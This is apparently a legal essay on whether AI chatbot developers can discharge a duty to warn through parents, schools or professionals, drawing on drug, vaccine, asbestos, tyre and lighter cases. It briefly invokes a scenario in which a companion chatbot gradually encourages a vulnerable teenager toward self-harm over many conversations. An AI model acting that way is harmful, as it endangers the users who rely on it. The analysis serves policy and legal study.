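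The Supreme Court of Texas reversed the decision and awarded her nothing. She had chosen the drug with her doctor before she saw the video, so the video could not have led her to take it. All her doctors knew of the risk. One of them told her in April 2003 that she might have the syndrome, and according to her medical records she wanted to continue the infusions. She had no evidence that a fuller warning would have changed her decision or theirs.

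The court also worried that if a video for patients created a duty to warn them of everything, drug makers would have a reason to stop giving patients educational material at all. A developer could similarly argue that if sending parents a guide or putting a safety message in the chat exposed a company to legal claims it would otherwise have avoided, a cautious company might do neither.

However, the ruling is narrower than its result suggests. The court did not decide what would happen if a company gave patients intentionally misleading information. It treated the video as a supplement to a treatment that a doctor had already chosen, whereas a chatbot's replies to a teenager are the product itself and the alleged source of the harm.

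### The argument outside medicine

Much of the reasoning is not specific to drugs. Intermediaries usually know the user and the setting better than a developer can. A mother may know that her son has just lost a friend, and a ward nurse knows which patients get confused at night. A developer could learn some of this only by collecting far more information about its users, which few of them would welcome.

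A supplier also has to be able to rely on someone else in the chain, or everyone in it ends up with the same duty to warn. The Hamiltons had argued that the doctor who ran the infusion clinic should also have warned the patient. The Supreme Court of Texas refused to extend the duty to him, because each provider would then have to second-guess the doctor who had prescribed the drug. Duplicating the duty may also cause problems when a school uses a tutoring app. If the developer, the app builder and the school must all warn the pupils of everything, each can easily assume that another has done it. A school that knows it is responsible for the warnings can train its staff and write a policy.

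Excessive warnings can also do harm. Centocor told the court that they confuse the public and can frighten patients away from drugs they need. If a chatbot opened every conversation with a list of psychiatric risks, users would presumably learn to scroll past it. How often people ignore warnings is an empirical question, though. Warning an intermediary instead of the user helps only if the intermediary pays more attention to the warning, and intermediaries ignore warnings too. The doctors in *Cornish* seldom consulted their product cards.

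The last argument concerns authority and privacy. Parents decide how to raise their children, and professionals answer for their own work. A developer that had to make sure a warning was understood might have to read a patient's conversations or contact a pupil without going through the school. It might tell a teenager something that the parents would rather raise themselves. Relying on the intermediary avoids these problems and keeps the developer from deciding what counts as a family emergency.

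Intermediaries don't always want this authority. The Texas Medical Association filed a brief in *Centocor* asking the court to reject the learned intermediary rule and hold drug makers responsible for warning the people their drugs might endanger. Doctors had an interest in that outcome because any duty the manufacturer sheds passes to them. Parents and schools might object for the same reason if a court gave them the doctor's role.

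### Professionals who use AI

The case for relying on intermediaries is most persuasive when the intermediary is a professional. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) compares an AI system that gives advice to a specialist consultant, such as a radiologist whose reading a physician relies on. The physician has to question the advice and reject it if it is plainly wrong, but can only do so if the consultant has been open about how certain the reading is. A consultant who presents a guess as a fact may be liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who justifiably relies on it and suffers a loss.

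Yao derives a conditional rule for AI from this and from *Centocor*. If a system built for lawyers, clinicians or other professionals gives them adequate information about its uncertainty, its sources and the limits of its competence, the professionals remain responsible for checking its output. If it doesn't, the developer cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to them. Yao would have the system provide explicit markers of uncertainty, confidence scores, the source of each claim, and a flag where the model's training data are thin.

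Yao applies this to *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which lawyers filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The developer might be liable if the interface had presented the invented cases as real ones it had looked up, with no sources and no prompt to check them. If it had instead labelled them as unverified and told the lawyers to look them up in a legal database, the lawyers would bear most of the blame for not doing so.

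This proposal is not law, but it improves on simply citing the drug rule because it specifies what the intermediary must receive. It is also hard to satisfy. A confidence score helps a lawyer only if it is higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes would hardly qualify, because it is the same for every answer and doesn't help the lawyer decide which citation to check.

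Yao does not extend the argument to companion chatbots. In a scenario based on *Garcia* and a related case, a chatbot gradually begins, over many conversations, to encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm. Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a design defect because nothing in the system checked where the conversation was going.

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, a bill that U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would write a similar bargain into law. It would protect developers from civil liability for errors their products make when a "learned professional" uses them to serve a client. The developer would first have to publish a technical description of the model and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and give professionals clear documentation of the model's known limitations, the ways it fails and the tasks it suits. A developer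 that discovered an important new way in which its product fails would have thirty days to update these documents, or lose its protection for harm that the delay caused.

The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis defends the bill on grounds of professional autonomy. It argues that licensed professionals are "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make", and that the present rules expose developers to liability even when trained people use their tools responsibly. But the bill would protect developers more than the drug rule protects drug makers. The drug rule settles only who must receive a warning, while the bill would remove liability for the error itself, unless the developer was reckless, committed wilful misconduct or fraud, or knowingly misrepresented its product. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, and the tracking site PolicySoup lists it as still in committee.

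The definition of a learned professional requires a licence or similar authorisation, ethical obligations, a duty of care to clients and independent judgement in using the tool. Being a parent, or a company that builds an app, is not enough to meet it.

### OpenAI on sharing responsibility with families

OpenAI does not go nearly this far in its public statements about teenagers. Before the G7 summit of June 2026, it wrote in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* that responsibility for young people's safety "should not fall primarily on parents or young people themselves". It said companies should build in safeguards by default and give families tools and information to guide how their children use AI. It also said companies should actively promote parental controls so that parents know they exist, which concedes that many parents might not know otherwise.

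A month later, in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), OpenAI put more emphasis on the role of others, writing that keeping young people safe online "isn't something any one company can solve alone". It was extending its alerts to tell parents when it had deactivated a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence, which it described as a way to inform parents while respecting teenagers' privacy. Vidhya Ramalingam, who runs Moonshot, a violence-prevention organisation that advised OpenAI, called parents' role critical but described this kind of access as "one of many measures" that teenagers will need.

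According to The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers*, OpenAI has similarly published instructions for how a model should behave with younger users, which small teams of app builders can adopt instead of writing their own. This shares the safety work between OpenAI and app builders, but it does not settle who is responsible if the safeguards fail.

None of these statements amounts to a claim that informing a parent or an app builder discharges OpenAI's own duty. They are policy statements, and a company's lawyers may well take a narrower position in court. Still, a plaintiff could quote the June statement against a developer that blamed the parents.

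### How much depends on the prescription

The Supreme Court of Texas excused Centocor from proving that it had reasonably relied on Hamilton's doctors because she had received the drug through a doctor-patient relationship. The court noted that suppliers in other industries still have to prove reasonable reliance. A developer that wants the same exemption therefore has to show that its intermediary resembles a prescriber.

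Few intermediaries control access as a prescriber does. A hospital does if it buys a system that only its clinicians can use. Parents have fairly similar control over Gemini, because Google requires them to switch it on for a child under 13. But a teenager can sign up for ChatGPT without anyone's approval, and a pupil whose school blocks a chatbot can usually open another at home. App builders control who uses their apps but not who uses the model, since the same user may be able to use the developer's own chatbot directly. Unlike the drug companies, though, developers could give intermediaries this control themselves, for instance by refusing to open a teenager's account until a parent had approved it.

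An intermediary's control over access is of little use without judgement. A physician using a diagnostic tool can weigh its advice against an examination of the patient, at least if the tool meets Yao's condition. The mother in the invented case has half of what Judge Wisdom described, because she knows her child better than any doctor would but has no training in how a chatbot behaves over weeks of conversation. She also can't see the conversations. If a court applied section 6(d) by analogy, it might well find that she was not in a position to reduce a danger that arose in those conversations, and that the developer had to warn the teenager. An app builder understands the product better than she does, but it makes decisions for a whole audience and has usually never met the user.

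In the prescription system, a regulator also checks the warning itself. The Food and Drug Administration reviewed Centocor's package insert, required revisions before approving it, and received regular safety reports afterwards. A doctor who relies on an insert therefore relies partly on that agency. A guide that a developer emails to parents gets no such review unless a legislature provides for one.

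The argument from trust applies better to some intermediaries than to others. A hospital patient could reasonably be alarmed if a chatbot contradicted the ward's doctors, and might refuse treatment as a result. It is harder to see what a parent would lose if the chatbot told a teenager that long conversations can deepen a low mood. The parent could still say the same thing or give better advice. And a teenager who then spends less time with the chatbot does not usually face the risk that a patient does by stopping a necessary drug.

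The difficulty of reaching users is the weakest of the four reasons when the developer runs the service, because the developer is already exchanging messages with the person at risk. It is a stronger reason when users have their accounts with a separate app builder. A 1986 Texas case discussed in *Centocor* is closer to that situation than any drug case. A bottle cap popped off a soft drink and hit a man named Alm in the eye. Alcoa had made the capping machine, but an independent company owned it, bottled the drinks and sold them, and Alcoa had no practical way to warn the buyers. The court allowed Alcoa to meet its duty through the bottler if it could prove that the bottler was properly trained and warned, understood the product's dangers and could pass the warning on. Alcoa failed the first condition because there was evidence that it had not adequately warned the bottler.

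## The case for making developers warn users directly

Suppliers ordinarily have to warn the people who will use their products, and the rule for prescription drugs is an exception. Courts have often refused to accept that a drug company or an asbestos supplier met its duty by warning someone else. Supporters of direct warnings can rely on these decisions because teenagers who use chatbots are often in the same position as the plaintiffs. However, some of the cases carry more weight than others, and one is no longer law.

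### Vaccines given to all comers

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, who was 39, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within thirty days he had symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist gave out the vaccine. Wyeth, the manufacturer, had described a small risk to adults in a leaflet packed with each bottle of 100 doses, but the pharmacist didn't read it and Davis never saw it. Davis did see the campaign's posters, which mentioned no risk. A Wyeth salesman had arranged the printing of posters that urged people to "KO Polio".

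Merrill (1968), in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories*, accepted that warning the doctor is ordinarily enough for a prescription drug. Wyeth's vaccine was legally a prescription drug, but the clinic gave it to "all comers" without a doctor weighing the risk for each person. Wyeth therefore had to make sure that the people taking the vaccine were warned, either by warning them directly or by obliging its buyer, the local medical society, to do so.

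Wyeth replied that the medical society knew of the risk, which was less than one in a million, when it decided to go ahead. Merrill held that neither the company nor the society could make that decision for Davis. The Surgeon General had predicted that about 0.9 in a million adults would catch polio naturally in 1962, the year before Davis took the vaccine. For an adult in an area with little polio, taking the vaccine was therefore about as risky as going without it. Merrill also thought Wyeth could easily have given a warning through posters, advertisements, a form to sign or a few spoken words. Judge Hamlin dissented because Wyeth had told the society what the Surgeon General said and the society was running the programme.

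*Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (Wisdom, 1974) extended this reasoning to a manufacturer that had no part in running the clinic. In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave the vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes. About two weeks later Anita fell ill with polio, which paralysed her from the waist down. The nurse had read Wyeth's leaflet, but the clinic's nurses did not pass its warnings on to parents. Anita's mother, whose main language was Spanish, had signed a form that released the state from liability but also contained no warning.

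Wyeth said it had not known that the clinic would give out the vaccine without a doctor's involvement. Wisdom held that it had every reason to know. Wyeth's own expert had testified that people in the industry commonly knew that "a great majority" of recipients got the vaccine in mass programmes or county clinics. The court upheld a verdict of $200,000. Courts now quote a phrase from Wisdom's opinion, "a knowledge of both patient and palliative", in defence of the drug rule, but he was describing what a doctor would have contributed in a case where no doctor was involved.

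A developer could also cite *Reyes*, because the patient, Anita, was a baby and the "direct" warning Wyeth owed was a warning to her parents. But Anita's parents made the whole decision for her, and a warning at the clinic would have reached her mother just before the nurse gave the drops. In the invented case, the mother is not in the room in the evenings, and her fifteen-year-old decides alone whether to keep talking.

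In a Nevada case, Jo Ann Allison alleged that Merck's vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella had given her seventeen-month-old son Thomas encephalitis, which left him blind, deaf and mentally disabled. Merck had tried to meet its duty to warn by contracting with a federal agency, the Center for Disease Control (CDC), to provide the warnings. The CDC's leaflet, headed "Important Information", mentioned a remote chance of "inflammation of the brain" but did not explain that this could mean permanent blindness, deafness or brain damage.

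In *Allison v. Merck and Co., Inc.* (1994), Springer rejected Merck's argument that it could reasonably rely on the CDC as the world's foremost authority on the subject. He wrote that a manufacturer may give someone else the task of warning but remains responsible for making sure the warning is proper. A jury could find that Merck had known the leaflet was inadequate and that the CDC worried about manufacturers warning too much. The court sent the case back for trial without deciding whether the vaccine had caused Thomas's illness.

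Springer admitted there was authority on both sides. Two years earlier, in *Mazur v. Merck*, a federal appeals court had allowed Merck to rely on its contract with the CDC. But that ruling had limits, according to a law-firm survey published by Mondaq. The court said that a company delegating its warnings to a third party would have to choose that party more carefully and keep it informed of newly discovered risks. It also held that the nurse supervising vaccinations at a school was not a learned intermediary, because she lacked a physician's training.

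### A patient who chose the drug herself

Carole MacDonald was 26 when her gynaecologist prescribed Ortho's contraceptive pill in 1973. Three years later she had a stroke that destroyed about a fifth of her brain tissue. A jury found that Ortho had adequately warned her gynaecologist. The label on the pill dispenser warned of abnormal blood clotting "which can be fatal", and a booklet explained that clots could damage the brain, but neither used the word "stroke". MacDonald testified that she had not known stroke was a risk and would not have taken the pill if she had.

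The jury decided that Ortho, the pill's manufacturer, had failed to warn MacDonald herself. The trial judge overrode the verdict, ruling that warning her doctor was enough, but Abrams (1985) reinstated it in *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp*. Abrams reasoned that a healthy young woman usually chooses the pill herself over other contraceptives, so her doctor plays a fairly passive part. MacDonald took the pill for about a year between doctor's visits, and patients can't be expected to remember everything a doctor told them months ago. Federal regulators already required manufacturers to give users written warnings, which showed that warning users directly was practical.

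Ortho argued that it had followed the federal labelling rules. Abrams treated compliance as evidence of care but not as proof that the warning was adequate. A jury could reasonably think that leaving out the word "stroke" had hidden the nature of the danger from ordinary readers. Mentioning death was not enough either, since jurors might believe that some outcomes, such as permanent disability, are worse than death.

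Under the decision, Ortho's written warning still had to advise users to ask a doctor about any concerns, and the opinion did not excuse Ortho from warning doctors as well. Similarly, a developer that owed a teenager a direct warning could still have reason to inform the parents.

*MacDonald* was a minority view when it was decided. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, listed more than a dozen decisions that had applied the drug rule to contraceptive pills, and knew of only one court that had required more. According to the survey on Mondaq, courts remained split afterwards. The Arkansas court that defended the doctor-patient relationship in 1991 was also ruling on a contraceptive pill. It thought the doctor had done enough to count as an intermediary by choosing the right dose of oestrogen.

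### A manufacturer that advertised

Norplant was a contraceptive consisting of six small capsules that a doctor inserted under the skin of a woman's arm. Women in New Jersey alleged that Wyeth had promoted it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*. They alleged that the advertisements praised its convenience but did not mention that removing the capsules could cause pain and permanent scarring. For its ruling, the court had to assume that these allegations were true.

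O'Hern (1999), in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc*, found that advertising undermined nearly all the usual reasons for the drug rule. An industry that had spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998 could hardly claim it had no way to reach patients. Advertisements that encouraged patients to ask for a drug by name already interfered with the doctor's role. O'Hern also doubted that doctors were passing warnings on. In a 1997 federal survey of 1,000 patients, only a third had received information from their doctors about dangerous side effects of their drugs. He acknowledged that the complexity of the information might still be a reason to leave explanations to doctors.

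New Jersey's exception is narrower than this criticism suggests. If a company's advertising follows the Food and Drug Administration's rules, courts presume its warnings are adequate, and O'Hern expected this presumption to settle almost every case. The women still had to prove that misleading advertising had substantially contributed to their injuries. Two justices dissented because they thought the state legislature had already written the drug rule into a statute.

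Few other courts have agreed. The Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule*, which criticizes both rulings, reports that no other jurisdiction followed *Perez* until 2007. The Supreme Court of Texas declined to make a similar exception for the video in *Centocor*.

### Intermediaries who knew too little or had a reason to keep quiet

Canada also accepts the drug rule, but in *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995) its Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice La Forest, that a manufacturer can rely on a doctor only if the doctor knows nearly as much as the manufacturer does. Susan Hollis received silicone breast implants in 1983, and one of them ruptured. Dow Corning had by then received dozens of reports of unexplained ruptures, but had not told surgeons that an implant could rupture during ordinary activity.

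Dow Corning also argued that the surgeon might not have passed on a better warning. La Forest rejected this defence. Hollis had to prove that she would have declined the operation if she had known of the risk, but not what her surgeon would have done if properly warned. Otherwise a patient might lose against the manufacturer because the doctor would not have passed on a warning, and also lose against the doctor, who never received one. American courts are divided on a similar question. O'Hern noted that some presume a properly warned doctor would not have prescribed the drug, while others make the patient prove it.

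In a Florida asbestos case, the intermediaries had a commercial reason to stay silent. From 1972 to 1974, William Aubin supervised house construction for his father's company in Sarasota. Workers sanded and sprayed wall and ceiling products, filling the air with dust. Other companies had made these products with Union Carbide's asbestos and sold them without warnings. Aubin didn't know that they contained asbestos. Doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma in 2008. A jury put 46.25% of the fault on Union Carbide and the rest on several of the companies that had bought its asbestos. The judgment against Union Carbide was about $6.6 million.

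Union Carbide had weak grounds for relying on its customers to warn users. According to Rothenberg (2012), in *Union Carbide Corporation v. Aubin*, the company conceded at trial that its customers put no warnings on their products and that it had known this. The appeals court nevertheless ordered a new trial on the warning claim because the trial judge had not told the jury that a supplier can meet its duty to warn through an intermediary.

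*Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation* (Pariente, 2015) restored the judgment. Pariente explained that a supplier may be unreasonable to rely on a company that would make its own product less valuable by passing on the warning, and that the more serious the danger, the harder it is to justify relying on anyone. But the Florida Supreme Court did not rule out that warning such a company could be enough, and it agreed that Union Carbide was entitled to argue that defence. The verdict stood largely because the jury instructions Union Carbide had proposed misstated the law. Two dissenting justices thought the instructions were accurate and would have ordered a new trial.

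### West Virginia's short-lived rejection

The most sweeping refusal came in 2007, when West Virginia's highest court rejected Johnson & Johnson's request to adopt the drug rule. *State Ex Rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl* (Davis, 2007) left drug companies with the same duty to warn consumers as any other manufacturer. InsureReinsure's *West Virginia Rejects the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2007) reports that the court considered the rule outdated because health care had changed and companies were now marketing their products to the public. The Federalist Society objected that the case did not involve advertising.

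In *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl*, two members of the majority added their own reasons. Maynard (2007) imagined a small-town doctor who prescribes a heavily advertised drug that injures a patient. Under the drug rule, the doctor would remain in the lawsuit and the manufacturer would drop out. Starcher (2007) thought the number of exceptions showed that the rule was bad policy. A dissent in the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals (2007) replied that the rule, with the exceptions in the 1998 Restatement, was well recognised and sensible, and that federal judges in the state had expected the court to adopt it.

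The state's legislature sided with the dissent in 2016, when it passed a statute that allows makers of prescription drugs and devices to meet their duty by warning health-care providers. In *J.C. v. Pfizer* (2018), the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals wrote that it "had previously declined to adopt the doctrine". *Karl* is therefore of little use as a precedent. A hospital could still share Maynard's complaint if it faced a lawsuit alone because the developer had sent it a warning.

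### What a developer can do that a vaccine maker could not

Merrill thought Wyeth could have reached Davis with a warning even though Davis never saw the vaccine bottle. A developer that runs its own chatbot can reach users far more easily. Its product already consists of messages on the user's screen, so it can add a warning at almost no cost and without help from a clinic or a shop. Under the Restatement test, this makes it harder for the developer to justify relying on a parent to pass on warnings than it was for the solvent suppliers to justify relying on a factory.

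The developer can also keep a record of a user's conversations. Wyeth could warn only of an average risk, because nobody knew which adults the vaccine would harm. A developer may be able to tell that a particular user has written about despair every night for three weeks. This weakens the argument that parents are better placed because they know the child.

The timing of a warning matters just as much. In *MacDonald*, a yearly appointment was too infrequent for a pill that women took every day. The guide in the invented case arrived once, months before the conversations became dark. The developer could instead warn the teenager directly in the third week that long conversations with a chatbot can make a low mood worse, and suggest stopping for the night and talking to someone they trust.

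The concern that developers would have to read private conversations is a stronger objection to alerting parents than to warning users. The model already has to process each message to answer it, and a warning that only the user sees reveals nothing to anyone else. Mistaken warnings would probably also do less harm than mistaken alerts, since a teenager can dismiss one more easily than a worried parent can.

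### Will users take any notice?

The most obvious objection is that people ignore notices. O'Hern quoted research on drug advertisements that supports this objection for vague notices. General advice such as "see your doctor" did not give consumers a sufficient understanding of the risks, and they often took it as a "general reassurance" that their condition was treatable. A permanent line under the chat box saying that AI can make mistakes may have a similar effect. A message that interrupts the conversation to describe a specific danger might be more effective, but research on drug advertising can't show that it would change what a distressed teenager does next.

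The heeding presumption can spare an injured user from having to prove that a warning would have worked. Wisdom applied it in *Reyes* because Anita's mother could have given only "speculative and self-serving" testimony about what she would have done if warned. Wyeth pointed out that the mother had gone back to the clinic twice for more doses after Anita fell ill. Wisdom gave this little weight because nobody had explained the danger to her on those visits either.

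A developer that warns users directly may avoid liability when a user ignores the warning. Wisdom described a Texas case in which a man named Jacobs connected a can of freon to the wrong side of his car's air conditioner, and the can exploded. He complained that the label had not mentioned this danger, but he had not read the label, and he lost. A duty to warn users directly could therefore encourage developers to fill the screen with notices and point to them in court. *MacDonald* offers some protection against this, because the jury there could reject a warning that mentioned death but was not clear enough about the injury.

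A developer's own product may also contradict its warning. Wyeth's leaflet disclosed the risk to adults, while its fact sheet for clinics called the vaccine completely safe. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), which the survey on Mondaq describes, California's highest court upheld a finding of negligence against a company that had printed the official warnings on an antibiotic but "watered down" those warnings by promoting the drug so heavily to doctors. A notice that a chatbot is not a person would be weakened in the same way if the chatbot's next message told a teenager that nobody else understood them as well as it did.

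What I find hardest to answer on behalf of direct warnings is that they assume a user who can act on them.

Merrill's reasoning was about a healthy adult who could compare two small risks and decide. A teenager in an acute crisis may be unable to do that, or may trust the chatbot more than a warning. Direct warnings are therefore more likely to help before the user's judgement has deteriorated.

### Which refusals fit a consumer chatbot

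Developers can fairly reply that most of these decisions, including Merrill, Wisdom, Abrams and O'Hern, accepted the drug rule for ordinary prescriptions. But as Abrams explained, a manufacturer generally can't discharge its duty to the people its product endangers by warning only the immediate buyer. Nobody needs a prescription to use a chatbot, so a court would presumably start from that duty and ask the developer to justify an exception.

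Critics also thought the vaccine rulings did damage. The Cato Institute's *Vaccines and Product Liability* argued in 1985 that decisions like *Reyes* threatened public health in order to compensate a few badly injured people. AI developers could similarly respond to lawsuits by closing their chatbots to teenagers, including those who benefit from them. That risk is a reason for courts to be careful about how much liability they impose, but a weaker reason to excuse a developer from giving a warning that costs almost nothing.

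The vaccine cases fit consumer chatbots best. No professional judges whether a chatbot suits a particular teenager before the teenager opens an account, and the developer knows this at least as well as Wyeth knew how county clinics worked. Other courts have followed these cases, and section 6(d) of the 1998 Restatement likewise requires a direct warning when health-care providers can't reduce the risk. The vaccine cases would give little support for requiring direct warnings where a physician uses a diagnostic model and judges its advice for each patient. According to Mondaq's survey, a federal court applied the drug rule to an oral polio vaccine that a doctor had given at a doctor's office.

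*MacDonald* resembles the teenager's situation almost as closely, since the user chooses the product and uses it every day with little supervision, but fewer courts follow it. *Perez* would matter only if a developer had misleadingly promoted its chatbot to users or their families, as the state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of doing. Chatbots also have no equivalent of the federal advertising rules that protected drug companies in New Jersey, so a developer could not count on the same presumption.

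*Aubin* doesn't apply well to parents. They may put off an awkward conversation, but they have no financial reason to avoid telling their child that a chatbot can be harmful. The case is more relevant to an app builder whose customers might leave if they saw a frank warning.

*Hollis* does not bind American courts, but its condition would be the hardest for a developer relying on parents to meet. A surgeon who receives a good report on ruptured implants can understand the risk nearly as well as the manufacturer, but a parent who reads an entire safety guide will still know much less than the developer about how its model behaves in long conversations.

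## The case that no warning replaces a safer design

Suppose the developer in the invented case had given the mother a clear, timely warning that long conversations can deepen a teenager's low mood, and had shown the teenager the same warning on the screen. Suppose the teenager had kept talking and come to the same harm. A claim for failure to warn would probably lose, but the family could still argue that the design was defective because the chatbot kept replying as it did.

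### From comment j to comment l

The American Law Institute has changed its position on whether a warning defeats such a claim. Under comment j to section 402A of its 1965 Restatement, the comment that gave rise to the heeding presumption, a product that carries a warning and is safe if the user follows it "is not in defective condition, nor is it unreasonably dangerous". According to Silverglate, in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts*, this gave manufacturers a basis to argue that a good warning defeats a design claim. A developer could similarly argue that a chatbot is not defective if a notice tells users to take breaks and not to treat it as a friend, and the chatbot is safe for those who follow the notice.

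The 1998 Restatement rejects that argument. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if "a reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". Comment l adds that where a safer design is reasonable, the seller must generally adopt it instead of giving a warning that leaves "a significant residuum" of risk. The Restatement explains that a warning may not reach people, and that those it reaches may be inattentive or have too little motivation to follow it. In its illustration, a worker loses his balance while jumping onto a moving garbage truck and catches his foot in the compactor. Large red letters on the truck told him to keep his hands and feet away, but a sign can't stop someone from slipping, and a guard might have prevented the injury.

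Comment l has limits, since an adequate warning will normally be enough if no safer design is reasonable. Comment f also lists warnings among the factors for judging a design, along with the size of the risk, the cost of the alternative and what consumers expect. A warning therefore counts in the seller's favour but doesn't decide the case on its own.

### Two tests for a defective design

California courts can find a design defect under either the consumer-expectation test or the risk-benefit test. Under the risk-benefit test, which many courts call risk-utility, the jury also compares the design with the alternatives. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, the 1998 drafters dropped consumer expectations as a separate test because they thought it led to excessive liability.

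Under the consumer-expectations test, a blunt warning may lower how much safety ordinary users expect, while advertising that stresses safety may raise it. In the risk-benefit test, a warning reduces the risk only to the extent that people are likely to follow it.

An ordinary teenager presumably expects a homework chatbot to get some facts wrong, but not to encourage despair. It is harder to say whether ordinary users expect a chatbot to notice that a user's mood has darkened over three weeks. The risk-benefit test suits that case better because it depends on what the developer could have built. But it requires evidence about training and testing that the developer has and the family doesn't.

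### The tyre with a good label

Roberto Martinez was leaning over a 16-inch tyre, fitting it to what turned out to be a 16.5-inch rim, when the tyre exploded and the wheel hit him in the head. A red and yellow label on the tyre warned users never to combine those sizes and never to lean over a tyre while inflating it. His lawyers argued that Goodrich, the manufacturer, should have used a stronger bead (the ring of steel wire that holds a tyre to its rim), but they did not criticise the label.

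In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court refused to follow comment j and upheld the finding of a design defect by five votes to four. Competitors had been using the stronger bead in some tyres since 1977. Goodrich's own expert testified that, on the wrong rim, the older bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch, while the stronger one would hold until at least 130. He and a Goodrich engineer said they would rather a loved one inflated a tyre with the stronger bead.

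Martinez knew that mixing sizes was dangerous, but he thought the sizes matched because he believed a 16-inch tyre had just come off the same rim. The label could not help him because he did not know he was making a mistake. A teenager could similarly accept that chatbots can be bad for people in a crisis without recognising that they have been in one for the last three weeks.

There was also evidence that Martinez's employer had not given him a working machine to hold the tyre down. The jury still held Goodrich entirely responsible for the injury. The employer's carelessness did not excuse Goodrich's design, and a parent's carelessness might not excuse an AI developer's.

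Justice Hecht, dissenting, agreed that comment j was wrong but thought the majority had gone to the opposite extreme. He read comment l as requiring a redesign only when the warning leaves a significant risk. The stronger bead would have made an explosion less likely, but Martinez would have avoided injury entirely by obeying the label and standing to one side. Hecht found only one other injury claim involving a tyre with such a label. He also quoted a California court's point that a power saw would look absurdly dangerous to a jury that had to ignore the saw's instructions.

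Hecht had the better argument about leaning over the tyre, since Martinez admitted that he knew not to do it. But that argument would help a chatbot developer much less, because Martinez was calm, experienced and able to step back. A fifteen-year-old in despair is closer to the man slipping off the garbage truck, and a court could find that a significant risk remained even on Hecht's reading.

In 1999 the same court considered a case about a child who had misused a lighter. LexPlug's *Hernandez Ex Rel. Emeterio v. Tokai Corp*, a summary of the case, records that Rita Emeterio bought disposable lighters for her bar and that her daughter sometimes took them for herself. Both women already knew that lighters were dangerous for children, so a warning could have added little. The court held that a product meant for adults can still be defectively designed if a child's misuse was foreseeable, a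 safer design was available, and the product's risks outweighed its usefulness to adults.

### How child-resistant lighters changed the number of fires

In 1994 the federal government stopped relying on parents alone to keep young children from starting fires with lighters. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, had estimated that fires started by children under five playing with lighters killed about 150 people a year between 1988 and 1990. From July 1994 it required disposable lighters to be made so that at least 85% of the children in a test could not operate them. In the test, manufacturers give children of about four a lighter without fuel that produces a light or a sound instead of a flame. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1210.5 Findings* (2012), the CPSC expected the change to add about 20 cents to the price of a lighter, and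 it rejected a 90% standard because many companies could not have met it.

*Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard for child resistant cigarette lighters* (Smith, Greene and Singh, 2002) compared fires that local fire departments had reported before and after the standard took effect. Because fires of all kinds were becoming rarer, the researchers used children aged five and over, whom the standard was not designed to protect, as a comparison group. For every cigarette-lighter fire that an older child started, children under five started about 2.4 in 1985–87 and about 0.9 in 1997–99. After adjusting for population, the researchers estimated that the standard had cut fires started by children under five by 58% (95% confidence interval roughly 38% to 77%). They calculated that it had prevented 3,300 fires and 100 deaths in 1998.

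The study has weaknesses. The first sample contained only 113 fires, the fire departments were not a random sample, and all three researchers worked for the agency whose rule they were evaluating. Their estimate also depends on the assumption that nothing else affected younger children differently from older ones.

Viscusi and Dalafave (2022), in *The Broad Impacts of Disposable Lighter Safety Regulations*, reached a similar result with different data, hospital injury records from 1990 to 2019. They estimated that the standard had reduced lighter injuries among children under five by 71%. They compared these children with adults, and found that injuries had also fallen among 5- to 17-year-olds. If that is right, Smith and colleagues probably understated the benefit, because their comparison group had benefited too. But Viscusi and Dalafave had only four years of data from before the standard.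 Over those years the injury rate for young children more than tripled while the rate for adults rose by 38%, so adults may be a poor guide to what would have happened to young children without the standard.

The two studies have different flaws but reach similar conclusions, so the standard probably prevented many injuries. They do not show that a safer design removes the need for adults to take care. Smith and colleagues examined 59 child-resistant lighters from fires started by young children and found that someone had disabled the safety feature on 13.

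When the CPSC extended the requirement to the long lighters used for grills and fireplaces, one manufacturer wrote that lighters were adult products and that supervision and teaching would make the rule unnecessary. Another blamed most serious injuries on gross parental neglect. The agency replied in its *Safety Standard for Multi-Purpose Lighters* (1999) that the children had generally been under reasonable supervision when they started the fires. Some had taken lighters from high shelves where their parents had tried to hide them. The law had always required a label telling adults to keep these lighters out of children's reach, and most adults already knew the danger, so the agency saw little use in another warning.

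Many of the lighters already had an on/off switch. The CPSC decided to test them with the switch on, because even careful adults forget to turn it off and a safety device should work automatically where practical. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that works only after a parent finds and enables a setting deserves less credit than one that is on from the start.

### The less certain case of medicine packaging

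Child-resistant medicine packaging is a better-known example, but the evidence for it is harder to interpret. Congress passed the law behind it in 1970, after a Senate committee concluded that parental negligence was not the main cause of poisonings and that a home contains too many hazards for adults to guard against all of them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities* reports that deaths among children under five from the products it covers fell from 216 in 1972 to about 24 a year in 2016–18.

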